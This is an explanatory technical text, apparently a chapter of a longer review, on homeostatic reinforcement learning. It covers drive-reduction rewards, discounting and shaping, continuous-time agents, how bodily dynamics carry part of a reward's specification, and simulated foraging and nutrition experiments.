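Keramati and Gutkin chose the exponents to match animal behaviour. Rats press a lever more times for a single reward if the reward is larger or if they have had less food. Thirst weakens responses for food, and calcium deprivation reduces the appetite for phosphorus. These four effects support the general shape of the function but don't determine its exact form, since many other functions would also produce them. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine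 Responding* acknowledges that it isn't clear how anyone could observe a drive function directly.

One way to test the formula is to offer very large rewards. Several older models multiply the size of an outcome by the animal's level of deprivation, which Keramati and Gutkin show is a linear approximation to their reward. For a robot 4 units short of charge, the approximation gives 8 per unit, so 8 units would give a reward of 64. The actual drive reduction is 16 for 4 units but 0 for 8, because 8 units leave the robot as far above its set point as it was below. If the formula is right, an animal should avoid an outcome that would overshoot its set point by more than the original deficit.

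The formula also makes the agent averse to risk. Suppose the robot is 4 units short and can choose between 2 units for certain and an even chance of 4 units or nothing. The certain option gives a reward of 12, while the gamble gives 16 or 0, an average of 8. In a simulation by Keramati and Gutkin, an agent could move between two compartments that supplied the same average energy, one reliably and one erratically. It learned to prefer the reliable one. A designer using the earlier list of shortfall penalties would have to choose a term or a weight to get this caution.

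The agent still has to observe its internal levels. The 2011 paper suggests learning over every combination of internal and external states. This form of state augmentation makes the drive reduction an ordinary Markov reward. The paper calls this "rather impossible in practice" because there are so many combinations, and recommends function approximation, for which researchers now use neural networks.

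### Why maximising the reward keeps the body near its set points

Write $D_t$ for the drive at step $t$. If the agent never dies and the drive is bounded, the return is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t &= (D_0 - D_1) + \gamma(D_1 - D_2) + \gamma^2(D_2 - D_3) + \dots \\
&= D_0 - (1-\gamma)D_1 - \gamma(1-\gamma)D_2 - \dots \\
&= D_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t D_{t+1}.
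\end{aligned}
$$

Each later drive appears twice, with a minus sign when the agent arrives at it and with a plus sign, discounted by one more step, when the agent leaves it. Since the agent can't change $D_0$ and $1-\gamma$ is positive, the policy that earns the most reward also has the smallest discounted sum of deviations.

Because the weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ add up to 1, the return is the current drive minus a weighted average of future drive. For example, suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and the robot starts 4 units short of charge with its coolant at the set point, ignoring the drain for now. If it starts refilling at once, its drive goes from 16 to 9, 4, 1 and 0, and its return is about 14.7. If it waits two steps before refilling, the return is about 11.9.

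Keramati and Gutkin's proof considers only paths that end at the set point, where the drive is zero, so it is narrower than the infinite sum above. They conclude that seeking reward and keeping the body stable are equivalent objectives. This is true of the best policy, but a learning algorithm may not find it. The theorem also does not show whether the set points are sensible, and small changes to them can have large effects. *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025) reports that the best foraging strategy in an unchanged environment can switch suddenly when the set point moves.

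### Discounting and its link to shaping

The argument fails at $\gamma = 1$. The factor $1-\gamma$ is then zero, and the rewards over any $T$ steps add up to $D_0 - D_T$, which depends only on the first and last drives. A robot that goes straight to its set point receives the same total reward as one that nearly runs out of charge before reaching it.

With discounting, the order of events matters. Suppose the robot is 2 units short of charge and will gain one unit and lose one unit, in either order. Gaining first gives rewards of 3 and then −3, which total 0.3 when discounted at $\gamma = 0.9$. Losing first gives −5 and then 5, which total −0.5. Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), both orders total 0. Keramati and Gutkin predict that animals offered such a choice will take the improvement first.

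They also suggest that this is why animals discount the future at all. That explanation holds only if the brain computes reward as a change in drive, which requires discounting for the animal to prefer the safer path. If the reward at each step were $-D$ instead, an animal could add up its deviations over a finite life without discounting and still prefer that path.

The drive reduction is almost a potential-based shaping term with the potential $\Phi = -D$. To see the difference, split the reward into two parts:

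$$D_t - D_{t+1} = \underbrace{-(1-\gamma)D_{t+1}}_{\text{penalty for deviation}} + \underbrace{D_t - \gamma D_{t+1}}_{\text{shaping}}.$$

The penalty defines the goal, and the shaping term gives the agent earlier feedback about its progress. Using the shaping term alone would remove the goal, because the return would be $D_0$ whatever the agent did. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin also note a link between homeostatic reward and shaping, which they credit to a 2024 paper by Yoshida and others.

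As long as the agent lives forever, rewarding it with $-D$ at every step and rewarding it for reducing $D$ lead to the same best policy, but the agent can learn faster under one than the other. A robot that starts 4 units below its set point and refills one unit per step receives −9, −4, −1 and 0 under the first reward, and 7, 5, 3 and 1 under the second. Only the second reward is positive when the robot moves in the right direction.

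### What happens when the agent dies

An agent that dies receives no further reward, so the infinite sum no longer applies. Keramati and Gutkin's proof doesn't cover this case, and the calculation that follows extends their sum rather than reporting a published result. If the agent dies on arriving at step $T$, its return from drive reduction is

$$D_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{T-2}\gamma^t D_{t+1} - \gamma^{T-1}D_T.$$

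The last term equals $(1-\gamma)(\gamma^{T-1} + \gamma^T + \dots)D_T$, so the return is the same as if the agent had stayed alive with its drive fixed at $D_T$ forever. With a reward of $-D$, by contrast, the penalties stop when the agent dies.

Suppose the robot is 2 units short of charge, and the only charger just offsets the drain. The robot can stay there and keep its drive at 4. If it leaves, it loses one unit per step and stops permanently after three steps, when the battery is empty and the drive is 25. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the returns are as follows.

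| Reward at each step | Stay at the charger | Run out of charge |
|---|---|---|
| $-D$ | −400 | −49.3 |
| Reduction in $D$ | 0 | −20.8 |
| Reduction in $D$, counting the drive after death as 0 | 0 | 3.8 |

With a reward of $-D$ and a high enough discount factor, a robot gets a higher return by running out of charge, because three large penalties add up to less than an endless series of moderate ones. At $\gamma = 0.9$, continuing to run is still slightly better, with a return of −40 against −43.7. Raising the discount factor to make this robot plan further ahead would therefore favor running out of charge.

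The last row shows why the usual advice about reward shaping, to set the potential to zero in final states, is wrong here. If a dead robot's drive counts as zero, the robot gets a reward of 16 on the step that kills it.

Rewarding the drive reduction protects the agent only from deaths that leave its regulated variables far from their set points. Suppose a robot at its set points can expect an average drive of 4 for the rest of its life. Living on has a return of −4, whereas dying in a fall down the stairs with both stores at their set points has a return of 0, the same as perfect regulation for ever. The designer could treat physical damage as another regulated variable or add a large penalty for being destroyed, like the penalty $F$ in the earlier list. Either solution requires the designer to anticipate the danger.

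There is little empirical evidence on which reward to choose. Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues compared several homeostatic rewards in simulation, and those based on the difference in drive performed best. This fits the calculation above, but the quicker feedback from drive reduction could also explain it.

A living agent also can't learn from a fatal mistake. Keramati and Gutkin tested how far a learner with no prior knowledge would stray from its set point. Their agent started 30 units away and could raise or lower its internal state one unit at a time. It never went beyond 40 units in a million trials, and among 100,000 agents running 1,500 trials each, the largest deviation was 61 units. A random explorer is unlikely to take many steps in the same direction, and each time it returns to a familiar state, it has already learned that moving further away is punished. The agents stayed within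 bounds even without discounting, so the failure at $\gamma = 1$ concerns which policies the reward ranks as best and doesn't mean every learner will drift far from its set point.

This result is encouraging but doesn't carry over directly to the two-store robot, because the simulated agent could reverse any mistake on the next step. The robot's stores drain no matter what it does, and it can refill them only after finding a station. If it explores at random, a store might well run out before it learns anything.

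### Acting before the need arises

An agent that responds only to a current deficit would have no reason to shiver while its temperature is normal. The 2011 paper shows why an agent that maximises return does have one. An animal at its normal temperature hears a signal that it will soon be in a cold place, where its temperature will drop by $\ell$ degrees. It can shiver first and raise its temperature by $k$ degrees. One step later the cold arrives, and one step after that its temperature returns to normal. Writing $D(x)$ for the drive at a deviation of $x$ degrees, the sum of the discounted rewards simplifies to

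$$V(k) = -(1-\gamma)\,\big[D(k) + \gamma D(\ell - k)\big].$$

Shivering before an expected drop in temperature creates a deviation now but leaves a smaller one later. If the drive is the square of the deviation, the best amount of warming is $k = \gamma\ell/(1+\gamma)$, where $\ell$ is the expected drop and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. When $\gamma$ is close to 1, this is about half the expected drop, as Keramati and Gutkin found. For a drop of 2 degrees, the animal should warm itself by about 1 degree, which gives a drive of about 1 for two steps instead of 4 for one. With $\gamma = 0.5$, it should warm itself by only about 0.67 degrees. At $\gamma = 1$, the total reward is 0 however much the animal shivers, so it has no reason to prepare.

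Discounting alone does not make it worthwhile to shiver in anticipation. The drive must also rise faster than the deviation, so that two small deviations are better than one large one. If the drive equalled the deviation in degrees, warming up by 1 degree in advance would reduce reward by 1 now and increase it by only $\gamma$ later, so the best policy would be not to shiver. The condition $n > m$ produces both this effect and the risk aversion.

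Keramati and Gutkin used the same reasoning to model an experiment in which rats received a daily ethanol injection after a distinctive cue. Ethanol lowers body temperature. The drop was large on the first day and gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the rats got the cue but no ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. They had evidently learned to warm themselves in response to the cue.

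In the simulation, each of 500 agents observed the cue and chose between a warming response and doing nothing. The ethanol arrived an hour later, whichever they chose. The reward for a choice was the discounted sum of drive reductions over the following 24 hours. The agents gradually learned to choose the warming response, and their temperature stayed closer to the set point. When the ethanol stopped, their temperature overshot the set point, as the rats' had.

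The simulation shows that drive reduction can teach an agent when to use a protective response, but the response was one of only two options and its time course was built in. A harder test would be whether animals can learn a new action for the same purpose. Keramati and Gutkin predict that they can, for example by learning to press a lever for warmth when a cue signals cold. They contrast this with theories in which anticipation is only a reflex.

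The best policy may also accept a larger deviation for a while. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin give fever as an example. During an infection, body temperature rises above its set point, which helps the immune system clear the infection and return to its own normal state. An agent that reduced every deviation immediately would suppress the fever and might stay ill for longer. The drive function contains no term for fever, and the temporary rise in temperature depends instead on how temperature and immune activity affect each other.

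### Bodies that change continuously

In the original theory, the internal state doesn't change when the agent does nothing. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) points out that such an agent can stop acting once it reaches its set point. A real body keeps using up its resources, so it has to keep regulating its internal state.

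Discrete steps also make the discount factor hard to interpret, because it applies per action rather than per second. A factor of 0.99 halves the weight of a reward 69 steps away. Those steps take about three and a half seconds for a robot that acts 20 times a second, but more than an hour for one that acts once a minute.

Laurencon and colleagues therefore define the reward as the rate at which the drive falls, $r(t) = -\mathrm{d}D/\mathrm{d}t$, and discount it by elapsed time. If $J$ is the total future deviation,

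$$J(t) = \int_t^{\infty}\gamma^{\,s-t}D(s)\,\mathrm{d}s,$$

then integration by parts gives the value of a policy as

$$V(t) = D(t) + \ln(\gamma)\,J(t).$$

Since $\ln\gamma$ is negative, maximising $V$ again means minimising $J$. For $\gamma = 0.99$, $-\ln\gamma$ is 0.01005, almost the same as the factor $1-\gamma = 0.01$ in the discrete version.

To choose actions, the agent uses a continuous form of the Bellman equation, the standard equation that relates the value of a state to the value of the states that can follow it. Let $\zeta$ combine the internal and external state, and let $f(\zeta, a)$ be its rate of change under action $a$. The smallest achievable deviation $J^*$ satisfies

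$$-\ln(\gamma)\,J^*(\zeta) = \min_a \big[\,D(\zeta) + \nabla J^*(\zeta)\cdot f(\zeta,a)\,\big].$$

The second term in the brackets is the rate at which future deviation changes under an action, so the agent looks for the action that lowers that deviation fastest. The agent knows the drive function from the start, but it must learn $f$ and $J^*$ from experience, and it trains a neural network to estimate each.

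Laurencon and colleagues tested this in a closed two-dimensional world with resources at fixed places. The agent could walk, run, turn, eat and sleep. Its body had two kinds of fatigue. Muscle fatigue stopped it from running, then from walking, and after too long without sleep it could only sleep. After training, the researchers mapped the agent's estimate of $J$ across the world for different needs. When the agent lacked a resource, the estimate was lowest near the place that supplied it.

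The maps suggest that the agent had learned where to go for each need, but they don't show how well it regulated itself or whether another reward would have worked as well. Laurencon and colleagues describe the algorithm as a proof of concept. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* used a simpler world with two resources, whose set points were 1 and 2. It reports that the agent, which started with very low levels of both, also learned to maintain homeostasis. In both studies the drive function was a small part of the model, because the researchers also had to write the rules for the body, including its fatigue.

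## How can the body and its environment carry part of the specification?

A reward for reducing the drive contains only internal levels and set points, yet an agent that learns from it has to find food, chargers or cold places in the outside world. Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues describe this as "outsourcing" the complexity of the reward to the coupled dynamics of body and environment. They call their agent a neural homeostat, a neural network that keeps an internal state stable by acting on its surroundings.

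### The outsourcing argument

Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The reward depends only on the internal state $h$, because it is the drop in drive from one step to the next.
2. The internal state changes by a rule $h' = f(h, x, a)$, where $x$ is the state of the environment and $a$ is the agent's action.
3. The agent maximises the discounted sum of its rewards, so an action can be worthwhile because of a change in $h$ that comes much later.
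4. The body supplies $f$ and the environment supplies the rules by which $x$ changes, so the designer doesn't have to write either into the reward.

A short reward function can therefore favour elaborate behaviour, because the body and the environment determine which behaviour keeps the drive low. However, the designer may not want this behaviour, and in a simulation someone still has to program $f$.

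Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin describe the same structure in terms of control theory. The cost function depends only on the agent's internal state, while its actions mostly change the external state. A hungry animal can't raise its blood sugar directly. It has to move to a resource that will, so the paper describes animals as foraging for "control forces" rather than for rewards. Such an agent typically starts with no model of its metabolism, its environment or where the resources are. All three affect what it learns to do, although none of them appears in the reward.

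The environment's contribution to the specification is easiest to see when the body stays the same and resources move further apart. In *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control*, simulated agents minimised a cost function combining homeostatic errors and the effort of moving. Their behaviour depended on the environment's layout as well as their needs, and they began to plan ahead when resources were sparse.

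### How an outside event gets its reward

Every outside event has an induced reward, which is the reward it brings through its effect on the body:

$$r(h, x, a) = D(h) - D\big(f(h, x, a)\big).$$

Keramati and Gutkin describe an outcome by how much it adds to each regulated variable, such as the amount of glucose in a meal. The reward for food follows from these amounts and the current internal state, so the designer never declares that food is good.

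Suppose an agent has one nutrient with level $s$, a set point of 0 and a drive of $s^2$. A piece of food adds 0.1 to the level, and the designer multiplies the drop in drive by 100. The reward for eating is then

$$100\,\big[s^2 - (s + 0.1)^2\big] = -20s - 1.$$

The induced reward for eating is 3 at a nutrient level of −0.2, 0 at −0.05, −1 at the set point and −5 at 0.2. If an illness halved the amount of food that the body absorbed, the reward at −0.2 would fall from 3 to 1.75, even though the reward function stayed the same. Doing nothing also has an induced reward, because the nutrient keeps draining. On each step without food, a hungry agent gets a small negative reward and an overfed agent gets a small positive one.

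An event that doesn't affect the internal state has an induced reward of zero. The two-store robot's charge and coolant are the same whether the floor is clean or dirty, so it gets no reward for a clean floor. Mopping uses up charge, so when the battery is low, the robot would get a slightly negative reward for it.

### The internal state as memory

To get the same reward for eating without using the level $s$, the designer would have to refer to the past. Suppose the nutrient starts at its set point and drains by 0.00015 per step. After $t$ steps and $N$ pieces of food, the level is $-0.00015t + 0.1N$, and the next piece earns

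$$0.003t - 2N - 1.$$

Each earlier piece lowers the reward for the next one by 2, and about 667 steps of draining raise it by 2 again. A rule based only on outside events would therefore have to track both the number of meals and the time. The nutrient level already combines the two in one number, so the body provides the state augmentation that the designer would otherwise have to add.

The agent also senses this level, so it has much of the information that determines its reward. Yoshida (2025) points out that when the reward is a function of successive interoceptive signals, those signals implicitly carry information about it. He suggests that a network with recurrent connections, which let it retain earlier inputs, may therefore learn to infer its most recent reward without receiving it as a separate input.

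The internal state records only what affects it, and different histories can lead to the same level. A battery's charge doesn't show whether the robot visited the coolant station before or after the kitchen, so a task that depends on the order of errands still needs a reward machine or other added memory. Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues simulated a body with only two nutrient levels, but they note that bodies with more complex dynamics have memory effects of their own, which might contribute to learning.

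### Two rewards for the two-store robot

For the two-store robot with set points $e^*$ and $w^*$, a simple bodily reward is

$$r_t = D(e_t, w_t) - D(e_{t+1}, w_{t+1}), \qquad D(e,w) = (e - e^*)^2 + (w - w^*)^2.$$

The designer could pay exactly the same amounts with a reward written over outside events. Let $N_e(t)$ be the number of steps the robot has spent at the charger so far, and let $g_e = \rho_e I_e(t) - \delta_e$ be the change in charge on the current step. As long as the battery has never been completely full or empty, the part of the reward that concerns charge is

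$$-g_e\,\big[\,2\,(e_0 - e^* - \delta_e t + \rho_e N_e(t)) + g_e\,\big],$$

and the part for coolant has the same form. This version contains two starting levels, two set points, two drain rates and two refill rates, and it has to keep track of the time and the visits to each station. The bodily version contains only the two set points, although the robot needs a gauge for each store.

The two rewards diverge when the robot changes. Suppose the battery is 4 units below its set point and ages until each step at the charger restores half a unit instead of one. If we ignore the drain, the rule based on outside events still gives rewards of 7, 5, 3 and 1 for the first four steps and a penalty for the fifth, even though the battery is still 2 units short. The bodily reward is 3.75, 3.25, 2.75 and so on, and stays positive until the battery reaches the set point after eight steps.

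The same thing happens when the environment changes. If someone fits the robot with a solar panel, a sunny window becomes a place to charge. The robot gets bodily reward for standing there from the first day, whereas it gets nothing under the rule over outside events until the designer adds windows to that rule. After either change, a robot with the bodily reward still has to learn the new behaviour, but the designer doesn't have to write a new reward.

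### Three ways to eat an unbalanced diet

Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues tested whether a change in metabolism alone could produce different behaviour under the same reward. They chose feeding because biologists can measure it over long periods using a method called nutritional geometry. An animal that can choose among foods usually reaches a characteristic total of each nutrient, known as its intake target. Researchers then confine other animals to a single food with a fixed ratio of nutrients. These animals can change only how much they eat, so they have to trade too much of one nutrient against too little of another.

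Biologists have described several ways of making this trade. Suppose the target is 12 units each of a red and a blue nutrient, and the only food has three units of red for every unit of blue. Three of these ways give the following totals.

| Pattern | Where the animal stops eating | Red eaten | Blue eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest distance | As near to the target as this food allows | 14.4 | 4.8 |
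| Equal distance | Where the surplus of red equals the shortage of blue | 18 | 6 |
| No interaction | Where it has enough blue, however much red that brings | 36 | 12 |

Real animals match these patterns only roughly. The shortest path from a point to a line meets the line at a right angle, so Morimoto (2023), in *Nutrigonometry IV*, tested the closest-distance pattern by measuring how far each animal's angle was from 90 degrees. For the migratory locust, which has a specialised diet, the average angle was within 10 degrees of a right angle on all five diets. For the desert locust, which eats a wider range of foods, it was off by as much as 31 degrees.

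*Using nutritional geometry to define the fundamental macronutrient niche* offers an ecological explanation. A generalist can overeat an unbalanced food now because it expects to find a complementary one later, so it tends towards the equal-distance pattern. A specialist has less reason to expect this and stays closer to its target.

Earlier modellers had used these patterns without explaining where they came from. *Evolving Nutritional Strategies in the Presence of Competition*, for example, assumes that individuals try to minimise their distance from the target. Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues wanted the patterns to emerge in agents that had to learn everything, including how to walk.

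### One reward and three metabolisms

The agent was a simulated four-legged animal with eight motorised joints, in a walled arena with ten red and ten blue food balls. It ate a ball by bringing its torso close. For each colour, it sensed the distance to the nearest ball in 20 directions, up to 5 metres away. Each nutrient had a set point of 0, and the agent died if either level went above 1 or below −1. At the standard rate of drain, an agent that started at its set points and never ate would die after about 6,700 steps, or five and a half simulated minutes.

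For all three metabolisms, the reward was 100 times the drop in $s_{\text{red}}^2 + s_{\text{blue}}^2$, minus the small penalties for posture and motor effort. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning explains foraging strategies* (Arikawa, Yoshida and colleagues, 2023), a two-page forerunner of the study, had introduced the update rules.

The plainest metabolism has the same form as the two-store robot's equations, with food in place of the stations:

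$$s_i(t+1) = s_i(t) - 0.00015 + 0.1\,I_i(t), \qquad i \in \{\text{red}, \text{blue}\},$$

where $I_i(t)$ is 1 if the agent eats a ball of colour $i$ on that step and 0 otherwise. Over the 8,000 steps of the later feeding test, each nutrient drains by 1.2, which is what 12 balls of that colour contain. We can therefore measure intake in balls and use the table's target of 12. With this metabolism, each level at the end is the amount eaten minus the amount drained, so the drive is the squared distance between the totals eaten and the target. An agent that minimises the drive should show the closest-distance pattern.

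To get the no-interaction pattern, the researchers held the red level constant:

$$s_{\text{red}}(t+1) = s_{\text{red}}(t).$$

The body discards any red nutrient at once, so red food can't change the drive. The blue level follows the plain rule, and the agent should eat until it has enough blue.

For the equal-distance pattern, they let a surplus of one nutrient make up for a shortage of the other, much as real animals can make glucose from other substances. The body first applies the plain rule, which gives provisional levels $\tilde{s}_{\text{red}}$ and $\tilde{s}_{\text{blue}}$. If one is positive and the other negative, it then converts as much as it can:

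$$s_i(t+1) = \tilde{s}_i - \operatorname{sgn}(\tilde{s}_i)\,m, \qquad m = \min\big(|\tilde{s}_{\text{red}}|,\, |\tilde{s}_{\text{blue}}|\big).$$

Here $\operatorname{sgn}$ is 1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. For example, a red level of 0.08 and a blue level of −0.03 become 0.05 and 0. Conversion doesn't change the sum of the two levels. On unbalanced food, both can therefore be at their set points only when the total eaten equals the total drained, which means the surplus of one nutrient equals the shortage of the other.

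Conversion also makes the body a more complicated memory, because the nutrient levels now depend on the order of events. Suppose red is at −0.05 and blue at −0.15, and the agent eats one red ball and waits 333 steps, during which each nutrient drains by 0.05. If it eats first, half of the ball becomes blue nutrient, and the levels end at −0.05 and −0.15, giving a drive of 0.025. If it waits first, red ends at 0 and blue at −0.20, giving a drive of 0.04. With the plain metabolism, the order would make no difference. A designer who wanted to write this reward over outside events would have to simulate the metabolism inside the reward function, because counting meals would no longer be enough.

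### Training, testing and what the agents ate

During training, red balls contained only the red nutrient and blue balls only the blue one, so an agent could satisfy both needs. An episode lasted up to 60,000 steps, or 50 simulated minutes, and began with both nutrients near their set points. The researchers trained a separate policy for each metabolism with proximal policy optimisation, a common algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy. Each agent trained for 500 rounds of up to 300,000 steps, or up to 87 days of simulated experience in total.

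For the test, the researchers froze the policies and changed the food. The arena still contained ten red and ten blue balls, but all now held the same mixture of nutrients. Across tests, the mixture ranged from four parts blue and one part red to one part blue and four parts red. Each agent had 20 runs of 8,000 steps with each mixture, and the researchers recorded how much of each nutrient it ate. They included only the runs the agent survived.

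The totals followed the expected pattern for each of the three metabolisms, and the agents' choices during training also fit the explanation. Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues recorded the first 100 balls that agents ate in each of 50 runs. Agents with the plain metabolism chose the colour that supplied the nutrient they lacked. Those that could convert nutrients ate both colours, but only when they were short of both nutrients, because they could otherwise convert a surplus of one to cover a shortage of the other.

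Agents with the plain metabolism departed furthest from theory when their food contained a lot of red. When they were short of the blue nutrient, they kept eating blue balls, even though these now contained mostly red, and built up too much of the red nutrient. The researchers suggest the agents were still acting on what they had learned in training, where eating a blue ball was always the right response to a shortage of blue.

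The reward was correct for the new food. Suppose red is at 0.3 and blue at −0.6. A blue ball from the training arena would bring a reward of 11. If the ball instead contains three parts red and one part blue, the reward for eating it is about −2.1, because the added red does more harm than the added blue does good. But the agent couldn't learn from this negative reward because its policy was frozen. The food's value now depended on the body, while the agent's expectations about which ball would help still came from training. Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues propose letting agents keep learning in the new situation, as insects do after a few hours with a new food.

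This error resembles the way generalist animals overeat an unbalanced food. The ecological explanation is that they have usually been able to find a complementary food, and the simulated agents had also grown used to an environment that contained both. If the resemblance is more than a coincidence, an animal's history could push it towards the equal-distance pattern even if its body did not convert any nutrients.

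For the same reason, we can learn little from the experiment about why real locusts eat as they do. Arikawa and colleagues thought the plain metabolism was not enough to produce the other two patterns, so they devised the two additional rules to produce them. Given those rules, the best totals follow from a few lines of algebra. The experiment adds evidence that a learning algorithm can come close to those totals when it controls only joint torques and receives the same reward in all three cases. Arikawa and colleagues also cite a report that solitary locusts follow the closest-distance pattern and gregarious ones the equal-distance pattern. Each of their agents had a fixed metabolism, so the model doesn't yet explain how an animal might switch between patterns.

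### Changing the reward instead of the body

In a second experiment, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues gave every agent the plain metabolism and changed the drive function:

$$D = \frac{2w_{\text{red}}}{w_{\text{red}} + w_{\text{blue}}}\,s_{\text{red}}^2 + \frac{2w_{\text{blue}}}{w_{\text{red}} + w_{\text{blue}}}\,s_{\text{blue}}^2.$$

The two weights always add up to 2, so only their ratio matters. The researchers trained agents with blue-to-red ratios of 1:1, 2:1, 4:1, 8:1 and 16:1. As the weight on blue grew, the agents let their red levels stray further from the set point. In the feeding test, the totals moved from the closest-distance pattern towards the no-interaction pattern, which the researchers had produced in the first experiment by changing the body.

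We can use the formula to calculate what an ideal agent would eat at each ratio, using the earlier example of food with three parts red to one part blue. These figures are not the study's measurements.

| Weight on blue to weight on red | Red eaten, in balls | Blue eaten, in balls | Red level after 8,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 14.4 | 4.8 | 0.24 |
| 2:1 | 16.4 | 5.5 | 0.44 |
| 4:1 | 19.4 | 6.5 | 0.74 |
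| 8:1 | 23.3 | 7.8 | 1.13 |
| 16:1 | 27.4 | 9.1 | 1.54 |

At 8:1 and 16:1, the red level passes the fatal limit of 1 before the test ends. This may be why the researchers left out some results, since they reported an average only where more than 10 of the 20 runs ended with a living agent. An agent whose body discards red can eat 36 balls' worth of red without harm. Both changes lead towards the same feeding pattern, but one leaves the surplus red in the body, where it can kill the agent.

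Changing the body can sometimes produce exactly the same rewards as changing the reward function. Suppose the designer gives red a quarter of the weight of blue, so that the drive is $s_{\text{blue}}^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}s_{\text{red}}^2 = s_{\text{blue}}^2 + (s_{\text{red}}/2)^2$. With equal weights, a body in which red drains half as fast and gains half as much from each ball earns the same reward at every step, provided it starts at half the red level. The two cases differ only in what the agent senses and when it dies, because the slower body takes twice as long to reach the fatal limit.

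A different reward could also produce the equal-distance pattern, although Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues didn't test this. On unbalanced food, an agent with the plain metabolism and a drive of $(s_{\text{red}} + s_{\text{blue}})^2$ would get the most reward by letting its surplus of red equal its shortage of blue. This formula is as short as the original. But the surplus and the shortage would both keep growing, and on the 3:1 food the agent would die after about 13,300 steps. With conversion, the body would use the surplus to cover the shortage, and the agent could live on the same food indefinitely.

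The choice between body and reward isn't always obvious from how a paper describes its method. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, one simulated agent has food and can either eat it or pass it to a partner that has none. Letting the first agent observe the partner's energy level did not make it share, because passing food never improved its own internal state. It began to share when the researchers coupled its internal state to its partner's, which they compare to feeling another's distress. In the equations, this coupling is an additional term in the drive:

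$$D = D_{\text{own}} + 0.5\,D_{\text{partner}}.$$

The partner's hunger doesn't change the first agent's energy, so the researchers specified the sharing in the reward. They could instead have put it in the body by making the first agent's energy drain faster whenever its partner was hungry. The original drive, with no term for the partner, might then have been enough to make sharing worthwhile.

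## What behaviour have agents with bodily rewards learned?

Agents with bodily rewards have learned to avoid poison, walk to food, build shelters in a video game and feed a starving partner. Almost all of them were simulated and had only a few internal variables.

Researchers were testing such agents before deep neural networks became common. Cos, Canamero and colleagues (2013) trained an agent whose internal state changed how much reward it got from a resource, and placed it in environments with different distributions of resources. How the internal state modified the reward strongly affected how well the agent's cycles of behaviour adapted.

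### Eating food and avoiding poison

Ashby's homeostat searched for stable settings at random, which takes far too long in a machine with many settings. Yoshida (2018), in *Homeostatic Agent for General Environment*, replaced the random search with reinforcement learning and derived the reward from the single aim of maximising the agent's probability of surviving many steps.

The probability of surviving several steps is a product, whereas a return is a sum. *On Reward Function for Survival*, which has the same aim, therefore uses a logarithm to turn one into the other. If $p_t$ is the probability of surviving step $t$, the reward is $r_t = \ln p_t$. The agent then maximises a lower bound on its survival probability, which in its simplest form is

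$$\ln \mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t\Big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_t\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everything that might happen to the agent.

A reward based on the average logarithm of the survival probability can rank policies differently from their overall chance of survival. Suppose one policy gives a 72 per cent chance of surviving every day. Another gives certain survival on half of all days and a 50 per cent chance on the rest, which averages 75 per cent. The average logarithm is −0.33 for the steady policy and −0.35 for the variable one, so the reward favours the steady policy even though it dies slightly more often.

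Yoshida's agents used a single reward formula to learn to eat food, avoid poison and keep their internal variables stable, even when they received images as input. But the designer of such an agent still has to decide how survival depends on the internal state, for example whether an agent with a nearly empty stomach has a 99 or a 90 per cent chance of surviving the next step. This is much the same decision as choosing a drive function.

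### Controlling a body

The survival agents chose from a short list of actions. Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues instead trained an agent to issue continuous motor commands, using only rewards it could compute from local information.

The drop in drive worked best among the homeostatic rewards that the group compared, and the nutrition study's constants suggest why. At a nutrient level of −0.5, an agent that receives −100 times its drive gets −25 per step before eating one ball of food and about −16 per step afterwards. An agent that receives 100 times the drop in drive gets about −0.015 on an ordinary step and 9 when it eats. The meal stands out more clearly with the drop in drive, which probably helps when there are hundreds of motor commands between meals.

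Later work by the same group gave agents richer sensory input. In *Reinforcement learning and neural architecture for behavioural homeostasis*, Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi (2023) note that earlier studies had covered only small problems, and they aimed for high-dimensional input and continuous motor control. According to the review by Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, a 2024 paper in *Neural Networks* extended the method to agents that combine several senses, including vision, and produce continuous actions.

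The evidence from physical robots is thinner. The review cites *Synthesising integrated robot behaviour through reinforcement learning for homeostasis*, a 2024 preprint by Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi, as showing that the approach can work in real-world systems. A robot is an important test of the outsourcing argument because physics, not the designer, sets the rules of its body. However, the preprint comes from the group that developed the method, and Yoshida also co-wrote the review.

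### Survival skills in an open-ended game

Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game that generates a new world of forests, lakes, mountains and caves for each player. The player has to find food and water, sleep somewhere safe and fight off monsters. *Unexpected Capability of Homeostasis for Open-ended Learning* applied homeostatic reinforcement learning to this game. To keep its internal state stable, the agent learned to forage, collect water, attack enemies and build shelters.

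This is the widest range of skills in any of these experiments, and it fits the outsourcing argument well. A shelter can be worth building because of what happens later to an unprotected player, even if the reward function has no term for shelters.

But elaborate behaviour alone doesn't show that a bodily reward is better than an ordinary one. Agents usually learn the game Crafter from a reward for unlocking achievements, and some of those agents have built houses, bridges, tunnels and plantations too. Crafter also suits a bodily reward unusually well, because its designers built it around survival.

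### A separate learner for each need

An agent with several needs usually combines them into one drive and learns from one reward. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) gave each need its own learner. They placed a simulated agent on a grid with a different resource concentrated in each of four places. Its four internal levels started at 0.5, had set points of 5 and fell by 0.004 per step.

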